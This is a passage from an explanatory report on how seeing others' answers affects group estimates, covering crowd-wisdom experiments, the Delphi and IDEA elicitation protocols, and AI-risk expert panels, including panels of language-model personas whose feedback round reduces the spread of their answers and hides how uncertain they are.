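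Lorenz and colleagues give a different explanation for the slight fall in error they observed. The geometric mean was below the truth on all six questions, so showing students the much higher plain average pulled their answers up toward that average and closer to the truth. With other questions, the same feedback might have pulled answers away from the truth. This kind of drift could explain the better medians in the 2017 experiment, but not the better averages, because an average stays the same when answers move toward it.

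Pilgrim and Becker pooled 2,236 group answers from six earlier papers, including both of these experiments. The spread of answers fell in 90% of cases. People who revised were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average became less accurate. The exception was centralised networks whose average got worse, where people who revised did no better than chance. The most accurate quarter of participants benefited too. Seeing other people's answers therefore usually helps someone improve their own forecast, but an organiser who wants the most accurate average has less reason to expect a gain.

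### Groups that talk before they answer

People in these experiments saw numbers without any explanation. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could discuss their answers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

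The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of the answers agreed on by just four groups had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first-round answers. The error left in an average of so many answers is mostly shared bias, so discussion must have reduced that bias. A second chance to think explains little of the gain, because on questions the groups had not discussed, averages of the second answers had under 3% less error than averages of the first.

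A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the advantage became clear only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. They also checked whether groups had simply combined their first answers by some rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. None of the seven rules they tried produced answers as accurate as those the groups agreed on. In a second experiment, 100 students said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments. This is weak evidence, because people may misremember a short conversation.

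In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 500 people into text chatrooms in groups of four and recorded their conversations. The answers the groups agreed on had 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Ten raters scored how much each group had combined its first guesses and how much it had broken the question into parts. A group could break a question into parts without anyone mentioning a first guess, for example by reasoning that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres per floor, which gives 350 metres, 26 more than the true height. Groups that did this more tended to have somewhat smaller errors (a correlation of −0.20), although their members' first answers were no more accurate than those of other groups.

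In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the question down or to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that broke it down were more accurate, but the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Their answers were more accurate than 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% for the other groups.

In a third study, 160 people broke questions down either in groups or alone. Those in groups ended up with smaller individual errors, but this may not be due entirely to reasoning together, since individual errors also fall when people merely move toward one another's numbers. The transcripts are some further evidence that reasoning together helped. Phrases that corrected an estimate, such as "too much", were more common in groups, and people whose conversations included more of these phrases were more accurate afterwards.

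### Seeing numbers and hearing reasons

In DeGroot's model, every revised answer lies between the lowest and the highest first answer. If four people all guess that the Eiffel Tower is less than 250 metres tall, no weighting of their guesses will reach 324, but they can reach it by counting floors. Exchanging numbers changes how much each first answer counts, while exchanging reasons can produce an answer that nobody had at the start. Exchanging reasons is therefore more useful against shared bias, as long as the members know different things about the problem or can spot one another's mistakes. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a similar advantage when language models discussed a question instead of only seeing one another's answers, but not when all the models in a group were copies of the same model.

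A persuasive but wrong argument can also mislead a whole group at once. Questions about the height of a tower suit this kind of reasoning because people know roughly how tall a floor is and can check each step. The evidence is less informative about forecasts whose parts are as uncertain as the whole.

### When exposure helps and when it harms

Conversation also lets talkative or persuasive people gain more influence than they could by exchanging numbers. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that the effect of discussion therefore depends on the group's first answers. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that an influential person pulls the average in the right direction equals the share of members whose first answers are on the same side of the average as the truth. Concentrated influence should help if that share is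 more than half and harm if it is less. In their experiments, discussion raised or lowered accuracy depending on the first answers, while exchanging numbers had a steadier effect. The rule doesn't account for overshooting, which happened when the forecasters followed the one who said 2048. An organiser also can't calculate the share without knowing the true answer.

The distribution of first answers can help predict whether social influence will reduce a group's error, and an organiser can see it before sharing the answers. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Influence concentrated in a few people tended to reduce the group's error when a few first answers were enormous, and to increase it when the answers looked more like a bell curve. A few huge guesses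 dominate a plain average, but a randomly chosen influential person is unlikely to have made one. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from simulations that a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps. However, an organiser who has the first-round answers can deal with extreme guesses by taking the median or the geometric mean, without letting participants influence each other.

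The average also becomes more accurate when better-informed people revise less. Pilgrim and Becker calculate that if a person's error has variance A, the group average's error has variance G, and the two errors are unrelated, the person should give their own answer a weight of G/(A + G). An expert whose error variance is a quarter of the group average's should therefore give their own answer 80% of the weight and the group average 20%. Experts who share sources with the group have less to learn from it than this formula implies.

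People also have to recognise who is better informed. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) had participants in laboratory networks repeatedly guess an unknown state, and found that participants imitated better-informed neighbours too little. Networks with central influencers did poorly even when everyone's private signals were accurate, and did better when the influencers had no private signal. DeGroot's model did not match participants' behaviour, so it is more useful for understanding why an average moves than for predicting how far.

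Keeping groups separate limits the effect of one group's errors. In the Buenos Aires experiment, discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Members of a group shared the errors of their conversation, but errors from different groups could still cancel out. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging revised answers from different groups, one per group, gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of revised answers from whole groups. The average of just five answers from different groups was more accurate than the average of all the first-round answers in the auditorium. An organiser with twenty experts could split them into four groups that don't see one another's answers until the end. Delphi surveys instead keep the experts apart and show them all the same summary, so a misleading summary can affect the whole panel.

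## How Delphi and the IDEA protocol control what experts see

Delphi is a survey conducted in rounds, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and may then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, devised it in the early 1950s as a substitute for committee meetings. They wanted experts to learn from one another without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the result.

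### A study round by round

In classical Delphi, as Rowe and Wright explain in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), the first questionnaire asks the experts only which issues matter. A facilitator turns their replies into precise questions, such as the year by which some event has an even chance of happening. Most studies skip this questionnaire and start with questions the organisers have written. Each expert then answers alone, and this first-round answer is the only one in the study that no other panelist has influenced.

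The facilitator calculates the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) and sends them to everyone. The experts then answer the same questions again, keeping or changing their estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. The facilitator passes the arguments on without naming who made them.

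The rounds end when the answers stop changing much, even if the experts still disagree. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to hold more rounds to force a consensus if the experts have solid grounds for differing. They suggest three rounds, and cite one study in which accuracy improved up to the fourth round and another in which it improved up to the third and then declined. The group's forecast is the mean or median of the final answers, with every expert weighted equally. Three rounds with human experts typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which has language models play the experts instead.

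### What each feature removes and what it leaves

In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, named three faults of meetings that the design should reduce: dominant individuals, talk that has little to do with the question, and pressure to conform.

Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to a dominant or famous colleague, because they don't know which estimate is the colleague's. It also lets them change their minds without losing face. They can still follow the majority, though, because the summary shows them where most estimates fall. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a Delphi-like experiment in which participants saw only summaries of the group's answers.

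Repeating the questions gives people time to think again, so some revisions are unrelated to the group's influence. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) lists time to reflect and seeing other people's scores among the important reasons participants changed their own. Some panelists also drop out after each round. If those with unusual views are the most likely to leave, the answers converge even if nobody changes their mind.

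Controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk, but it gives the facilitator a good deal of power, because a summary can hide a split in the panel. If half the panelists rate the importance of something at 2 out of 9 and the other half at 8, the mean of 5 matches nobody's view. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* describes three medical surveys. Panelists saw the mean rating in two of them. The third used the percentage of high ratings instead, because it showed disagreements between groups more clearly.

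Some online Delphi surveys drop the rounds and update the summary continuously. Experts then see different summaries depending on when they join (i2Insights, *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, 2026). The earliest answers can influence everyone who comes later, as they can when experts answer in turn. Organisers can keep the rounds by making everyone respond before anyone may respond again, but this keeps first-round answers independent only if they also hide the summary until everyone has answered once.

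The group's answer is an average, so panelists don't have to agree, and the estimate of someone who refuses to change it still counts. Dalkey expected that a considerable spread might remain at the end. The average still contains any bias the experts share, and the rounds don't make them draw on different sources. Organisers can only address this when they choose the panel, and Rowe and Wright advise recruiting people from different specialities.

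### The first study and the pull of the median

The first Delphi panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. RAND asked them how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360.

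RAND kept the report secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then presented the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. Because nobody knew the true number of bombs, the study could show that experts converge but not that they become more accurate.

In 1968, RAND tested accuracy by asking students questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the students saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The gain in accuracy was small compared with the fall in the spread of answers.

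Dalkey found that the farther an answer was from the median, the more likely a student was to change it, and the bigger the change. Students whose answers were far from the truth also moved more, but this effect was much weaker than what he called the "pull of the median".

A group's median does not become more accurate just because members move toward it. In RAND's groups, the students who kept their first answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. Dalkey noted that this explained only part of the groups' improvement. The decentralised networks of Becker and colleagues also improved because the people who changed their answers less had been more accurate.

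Convergence also made the results harder to interpret. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, so the spread roughly indicated the group's likely error. It still understated that error, because the students shared some bias. After feedback it understated the error by more, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Readers who see only the final round will therefore tend to overrate its accuracy, which is a strong reason to publish the first-round answers too.

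### Compliance or learning

Someone who knows little about a question should move toward the median, because the group's answer is probably better than their own. Convergence therefore can't show whether people have learned something or complied. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique published by RAND, Sackman argued that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles. In *Delphi Critique*, he attributed Delphi's consensus to group suggestion.

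Panelists' answers can move away from the group median as well as toward it. Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, followed 55 participants in two online panels that held a discussion between two rounds of ratings. Across 1,846 pairs of first and second answers, the second moved toward the group median in 28%, moved away from it in 19% and stayed the same in the rest. Some of the movement toward the median would have happened without any influence from the group, since a person whose first answer was extreme by accident tends to give a less extreme one when asked again. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

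Experiments that vary what people see are more informative. In 1996 Rowe and Wright had participants make repeated forecasts with no feedback, with means and medians, or with other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts but improved the most, because their changes tended to be toward the truth. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate. Two studies from the 1980s had compared Delphi feedback with asking people again without feedback, and suggested that the feedback was useless or even harmful.

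In Dalkey's experiments, showing students reasons along with the median and quartiles improved the group's answers no more than showing them the numbers alone. Perhaps the median drew attention away from the reasons. Dalkey also collected reasons only from students whose answers lay outside the middle half, whereas Rowe and Wright let everyone give them.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events and then showed them between 6 and 18 other people's answers, with reasons. The share of these answers that contradicted the participant's own was always two-thirds. Even so, people changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and changes for the better were about as common as changes for the worse.

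Participants saw an opposing majority whether they were right or wrong, so only the reasons could help them tell which they were. More answers were right than wrong at the start, and equal numbers changed in each direction, so people who were wrong were somewhat more likely to change their minds. The effect was modest, but the reasons came from ordinary online participants, and a yes-or-no answer can't be partly revised. Members of an expert panel might learn more from each other's arguments.

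### How accurate Delphi is

Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two, while in one further study the result depended on the type of question. It did not consistently outperform other structured procedures.

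The score of 12 to 2 overstates the evidence for Delphi. Only five of the 12 studies found a significant increase in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In the others, the advantage was inconsistent, too small to be statistically significant, or present only under some conditions. In one of them, accuracy rose when panels answered questions from their own field and fell when they answered questions outside it. Many of the comparisons also used the panel's own first round as the benchmark, so the measured benefit of Delphi includes any accuracy people gain just by reconsidering their answers.

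A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. *Improving deliberation*, by Collins, describes an experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which Delphi had 2.3% less forecast error than an average of the individual estimates. Groups that chose one member to decide for them had 7.5% less. The chosen members were often the best forecasters in their groups, but after the discussion they tended to move toward the group's mean, which made their answers worse.

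The evidence therefore supports replacing a meeting with Delphi more strongly than adding rounds to a survey that already collects private answers. Most of it comes from simplified laboratory versions of Delphi, which often used students and gave only numbers as feedback. Rowe and Wright think Delphi might do better with real experts who exchange reasons.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It is a modified Delphi in which experts can talk to one another but do not aim for consensus.

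In the first step, each expert studies the question and the background material and answers alone. If the answer is a quantity, the protocol asks for four things in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best guess;
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

The order makes experts consider low and high values before they commit to a best guess. Rowe and Wright note that people who start from a central estimate tend to give ranges that stay too close to it.

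Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the organisers have to rescale the ranges before comparing them. If an expert gives a lowest value L, a highest value H, a best guess B and a confidence C, the range at a common confidence S runs from

B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (H − B) × S/C.

An expert who gives a low estimate of 2030, a high estimate of 2051 and a best guess of 2036, with 60% confidence in the range, would thus have an 80% range of 2028 to 2056. The rescaling assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, which is a convenient convention rather than a fact about how people think.

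In the second step, the experts see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these mathematically, often by taking a plain average. In their workshop, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues gave experts 7.5 minutes per question for the first estimate, 5 for discussion and 2.5 for the second. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA with a best guess and a range for each quantity.

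The IDEA protocol lets disagreements remain because experts can differ for good reasons. Discussion should clear up different readings of the question, but when experts interpret the evidence differently, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty, and pressing them to agree would hide it.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert's 80% range is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2048 to 2052. Averaging the endpoints gives 2038 to 2042, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give to each year preserves both views. Organisers who average the ranges should also publish the individual answers.

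Murray and colleagues cite research in which the discussion step improved accuracy. Results are less clear for the nominal group technique, an older method related to IDEA in which people estimate, talk and then estimate again in private. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which it was more accurate than Delphi, one in which Delphi was more accurate and three with no notable difference. They suspect that talking gives too much influence to the most vocal or eloquent members.

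### The Sheffield and Cooke methods

The Sheffield method, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private judgments. Each expert gives a range, a median and quartiles, and a facilitator turns these into probability distributions for the group to discuss. The experts then have to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion. The agreed distribution can take account of how good each argument was, which a formula can't do, but reaching it again exposes the experts to the pressures of a meeting.

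Roger Cooke's classical model does not require experts to discuss their answers. Experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5% figures, nine between those and the medians, nine between the medians and the 95% figures, and one above. Experts whose results are far from this pattern get little or no weight. Among the rest, those with narrower ranges get more. The model then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

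In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested these weights on questions they had not used to calculate them. The weights beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a score that combines calibration with narrowness, mainly because they produced narrower ranges. The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones, and such questions are hard to write for events without precedent.

| Method | What experts see before their final answer | Discussion | Result |
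|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summary, sometimes with reasons | No | Mean or median of final answers |
| IDEA | Individual answers and reasons | Yes | Average of private second answers |
| Sheffield | Individual distributions and arguments | Yes | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke | Nothing from the other experts | Not needed | Average weighted by test results |

### Choosing a design

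Whichever method they choose, organisers should record every first-round answer before giving the panel any feedback, and publish it beside the final one. Readers can then see how much the answers changed and whether a few people account for most of the change. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can check whether the revisions improved accuracy and, with enough questions, estimate how correlated the experts' errors were before the experts influenced one another.

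Panelists should see reasons before numbers. The experiments above did not test this order, but Rowe and Wright's participants improved most when they saw reasons without averages. Also, an expert who hasn't seen the median can't drift toward it. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) also recommends drawing out detailed reasoning and using it as the feedback.

Everyone should give reasons, since experts with the same estimate may have different grounds for it. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, some researchers share only the comments of people whose ratings were especially high or low. If only those people have to explain their ratings, a panelist can avoid explaining by moving toward the middle. The numbers that experts eventually see need not include the median. Dalkey suggested telling each expert only how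 their estimate ranks, for instance that it is higher than 80% of the others, which gives them a reason to reconsider without giving them a number to move toward.

Organisers should also avoid rewarding agreement. Many health studies look for consensus, often by counting how many panelists give similar ratings, but the result depends on the rating scale. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison of three scales. With a 75% cut-off, the five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. It is safer to stop when answers are stable, tie any payment to accuracy, and report the final spread even if it is wide.

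## Panels on AI risk that share answers between rounds

Several research teams have asked panels about AI risk, shown the members one another's answers and let them revise their own. Most of the questions have no known answer yet, so nobody can score the panels for accuracy. The studies do provide evidence on how much people change their answers after seeing others', and on whether a second panel would have reached the same conclusions.

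### A Delphi study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

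To rate severity over the next five years, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings and the other experts' anonymous comments. An AI-generated summary appeared above the comments, and any slant in it could have affected every expert who read only the summary. Some experts clearly read the comments too and weren't persuaded by them. One complained that others were not "appreciating the proactive role that users play" in producing toxic content.

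To save time, the survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers in later rounds. An unchanged rating may therefore mean that the expert reconsidered it and kept it, or just clicked through. Pre-filling probably keeps final answers closer to first ones, which limits drift toward the panel's view but may also limit learning.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives figures for how much the ratings or their spread changed between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement already existed in September and how much developed after the experts saw the feedback. The data are public, and if they include every round, others could work this out.

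The experts may also have shared errors before the study began. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through their own database, nominations by participants, an open sign-up form and professional networks. Participants are likely to nominate people who read the same work they do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field.

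The study's confidence intervals don't allow for errors that the experts share. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts in that field answered, this interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a hundred forecasters, the typical error of the average would be about 12 points, not the 2.4 implied by the interval. The real correlation is unknown, but the interval is right only if that correlation is zero.

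Experts chosen in another way might have given quite different numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) made private forecasts, then argued in mixed teams. The two groups' forecasts about AI converged little. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament as evidence that domain experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

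The two studies' figures are hard to compare directly because Karger and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at 800 million deaths, instead of the Delphi study's one million. Tournament estimates of such a catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's.

### What the consensus thresholds measure

Saeri and colleagues counted experts as having reached consensus on a vulnerability or responsibility rating if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly at the median. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition, so it is unclear how strict the test was. The researchers applied no such threshold to severity, because each expert had given a distribution instead of a single rating.

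Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The second condition for consensus may explain part of this difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the raters must have chosen 5, but a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3. For example, if 30% choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the rating fails the second condition.

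The first condition has the opposite effect, because three of the five options are within one point of a 3, but only two are within one point of a 5. The contrast is therefore more impressive if the charts used only the first condition.

Either way, the thresholds measure how much experts agreed after two rounds of feedback. Agreement at that stage can't show that the experts reached their views independently or that they were right. Questions of responsibility may have no correct answer, and Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over them as largely normative. Accuracy matters a great deal for judgments of severity, where experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

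### Two groups with the same questions

A panel that discusses its answers can reach agreement that a second panel would not share. Murray and colleagues could check for this in their IDEA workshop because they split the participants into two groups. Both groups estimated how likely a criminal gang would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. They gave an estimate for each of five hacking exercises, assuming each time that the exercise was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest exercise and 330 minutes on the hardest. The organisers told everyone that the gang's chance of success without a model was 25%.

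The organisers placed people from the same organisation in different groups and gave each group members from the public and private sectors. Nine people attended, and two left after the first hour. The organisers dropped the answers of two others who had misread the question, which left three people in group A and two in group B for the third exercise. The table lists the estimates before and after discussion, in percent, with the experts in the same order each time.

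| Exercise | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (7 minutes) | 30, 28, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25, 75, 25.5 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| Second (42 minutes) | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 |
| Third (123 minutes) | 40, 30, 50 | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. In the first exercise, one member of group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%, perhaps because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding, which is one of its purposes. In the fourth, group A's estimates went from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%. The group's average rose by almost 7 points, mostly because the lowest estimate increased.

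The two groups still ended far apart. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 points over the five exercises. Members of group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Members of group B replied, in effect, that such exercises are isolated puzzles, while developing real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for that work.

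Discussion may not have caused the whole gap. In the second exercise, group A's estimates already averaged 43% and group B's 27% before either group discussed it. But these answers were not fully independent, because each group had already discussed the first exercise and its members knew how the others reasoned. In the first exercise, before that discussion, group A's estimates averaged 30% and two of the three members of group B said about 25%. With so few people, the later gap could reflect who happened to be in each group, what they said to one another, or both. Separating these explanations would take many groups, as in the Music Lab experiments.

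Splitting the panel was still useful. Anyone who saw only group B's answers to the third exercise, 30% and 30%, would have concluded that the experts agreed. Experts in the other group, given the same material, gave estimates up to 15 points higher. The split also helped show that the experts disagreed about whether success in hacking exercises is good evidence about real attacks.

Murray and colleagues combined the two groups and calculated a confidence interval from the individual estimates. This interval is probably too narrow, because members of each group had heard the same arguments, so their answers were closer to two independent judgments than to five. Nor can we detect errors that both groups shared by comparing their estimates. Both groups started from the same 25%, read the same descriptions and worked through the exercises from easiest to hardest. Some participants said this order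 made them inclined to raise their estimate each time.

### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol for a longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, including the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack. Each expert estimated these quantities for five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per round. Superforecasters led the online discussion.

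Lorenz and Fritz found that a measure of the spread among experts fell by about a quarter between the two rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. Yet only 0.6% of the experts' written reasons across both rounds mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. Experts evidently moved toward the group without writing that they had. Organisers who want to know how much the group influenced experts should therefore compare the numerical answers from the two rounds rather than rely on the written reasons.

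Murray and colleagues also checked whether the ransomware experts were less certain when their estimates were unusual. For each expert, they correlated the width of the stated range with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues reason that people with equal access to information should be less sure of themselves when their peers disagree, so experts with low correlations may be over- or underconfident.

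That reasoning is sound only if the experts have the same information. An expert with good evidence that the others lack has reason to be confident and far from the average, and that expert's estimate adds the most to the panel. Organisers who used the measure to weight experts would penalise such people. Murray and colleagues note that the measure doesn't assess accuracy and that the whole panel could be far from the truth.

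The experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about those quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises simply because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

### Model personas in place of experts

To save time, researchers have tried using language models as the panel. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, Scalable Delphi, five personas run on the same language model. Each persona is a role that the prompt tells the model to play, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The personas answer separately, then a model acting as mediator writes a summary for them to read before they revise. Lorenz and Fritz ran one panel on GPT-5.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, and gave both panels the questions from the ransomware study.

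| Average difference per question | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas on the same base model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Between base models playing the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback removed about 80% of the difference between personas but only 8% of the difference between base models. Each persona saw a summary of its own panel's answers, and every persona on that panel ran on the same model. The summary could bring their answers closer together, but it contained no information about what the other model would have answered.

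The final spread is misleading because it shows only private errors, which are the differences that the personas introduce. When a base model gets something wrong on a question, the error tends to affect all five personas, so it does not show in the spread. Feedback reduces the private errors but leaves most of this shared error in place.

The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of the correlation. If the difference between base models stands for the shared error and the difference between personas for the private error, the correlation before feedback is

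ρ = 4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²) = 0.8,

and five personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. After feedback, the correlation is about 0.99 and the effective number is almost exactly 1. The average hasn't necessarily become less accurate. But someone who took the half-point spread as a margin of error would be badly misled, since changing the base model alone moves the answer by more than 4 points. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it leaves out every error that the two base models have in common.

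Changing the personas makes little difference by comparison. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters for the malware workshop questions, the panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between base models rather than by the final spread.

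### A correct outlier gives way

One question in the ransomware study shows how feedback can remove a correct answer. The question was about the size of ransoms, and the background sheet said that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The human experts interpreted the question as being about the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each base model instead started from the average over all victims, which is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

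On the Opus panel, the fifth persona read the question as the human experts had and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. The other four gave estimates between $170,000 and $180,000. The mediator reported the lowest, average and highest estimates and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". This is plain conformity, since the persona gave no reason other than its distance from the group. The fifth persona on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

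When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first-round estimate for that level of AI was within 6% of $550,000. The misreading had affected most personas on both base models, so comparing the models would not have exposed it. The clue to the misreading was the lone high estimate in the first round, which became much less visible once the Opus panel revised its answers.

Under a scenario of strong warming, the two models' panels also agreed that ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050, while the median estimate from a panel of human experts was 120 millimetres. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer, but agreement between base models is weak evidence of accuracy if their training data overlap.

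On other questions the base models differed widely. When asked how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks with the help of the most capable AI, starting from a baseline of 10, the Opus panel ended at 175 and the GPT-5.1 panel at 27, while the human median was 30. The two model panels had been about as far apart in the first round. Their written reasons listed much the same obstacles to attackers, so reading them would not have shown why one estimate was six times the other.

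### How far to trust a panel of personas

Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy by having the panels predict how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks. On each benchmark, the predictions of both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 or higher and missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that such panels can make useful estimates from background material. Because the personas answered only once, these tests don't show whether feedback improves the estimates.

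Murray and colleagues also used five personas in their ransomware study, all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried a second round, found that it didn't significantly change the quality of the estimates, and dropped it. So far, feedback among personas on one base model has clearly removed information about uncertainty and has not been shown to improve accuracy. The personas' stated ranges are a poor replacement for the lost spread in their estimates, because in the benchmark tests those ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

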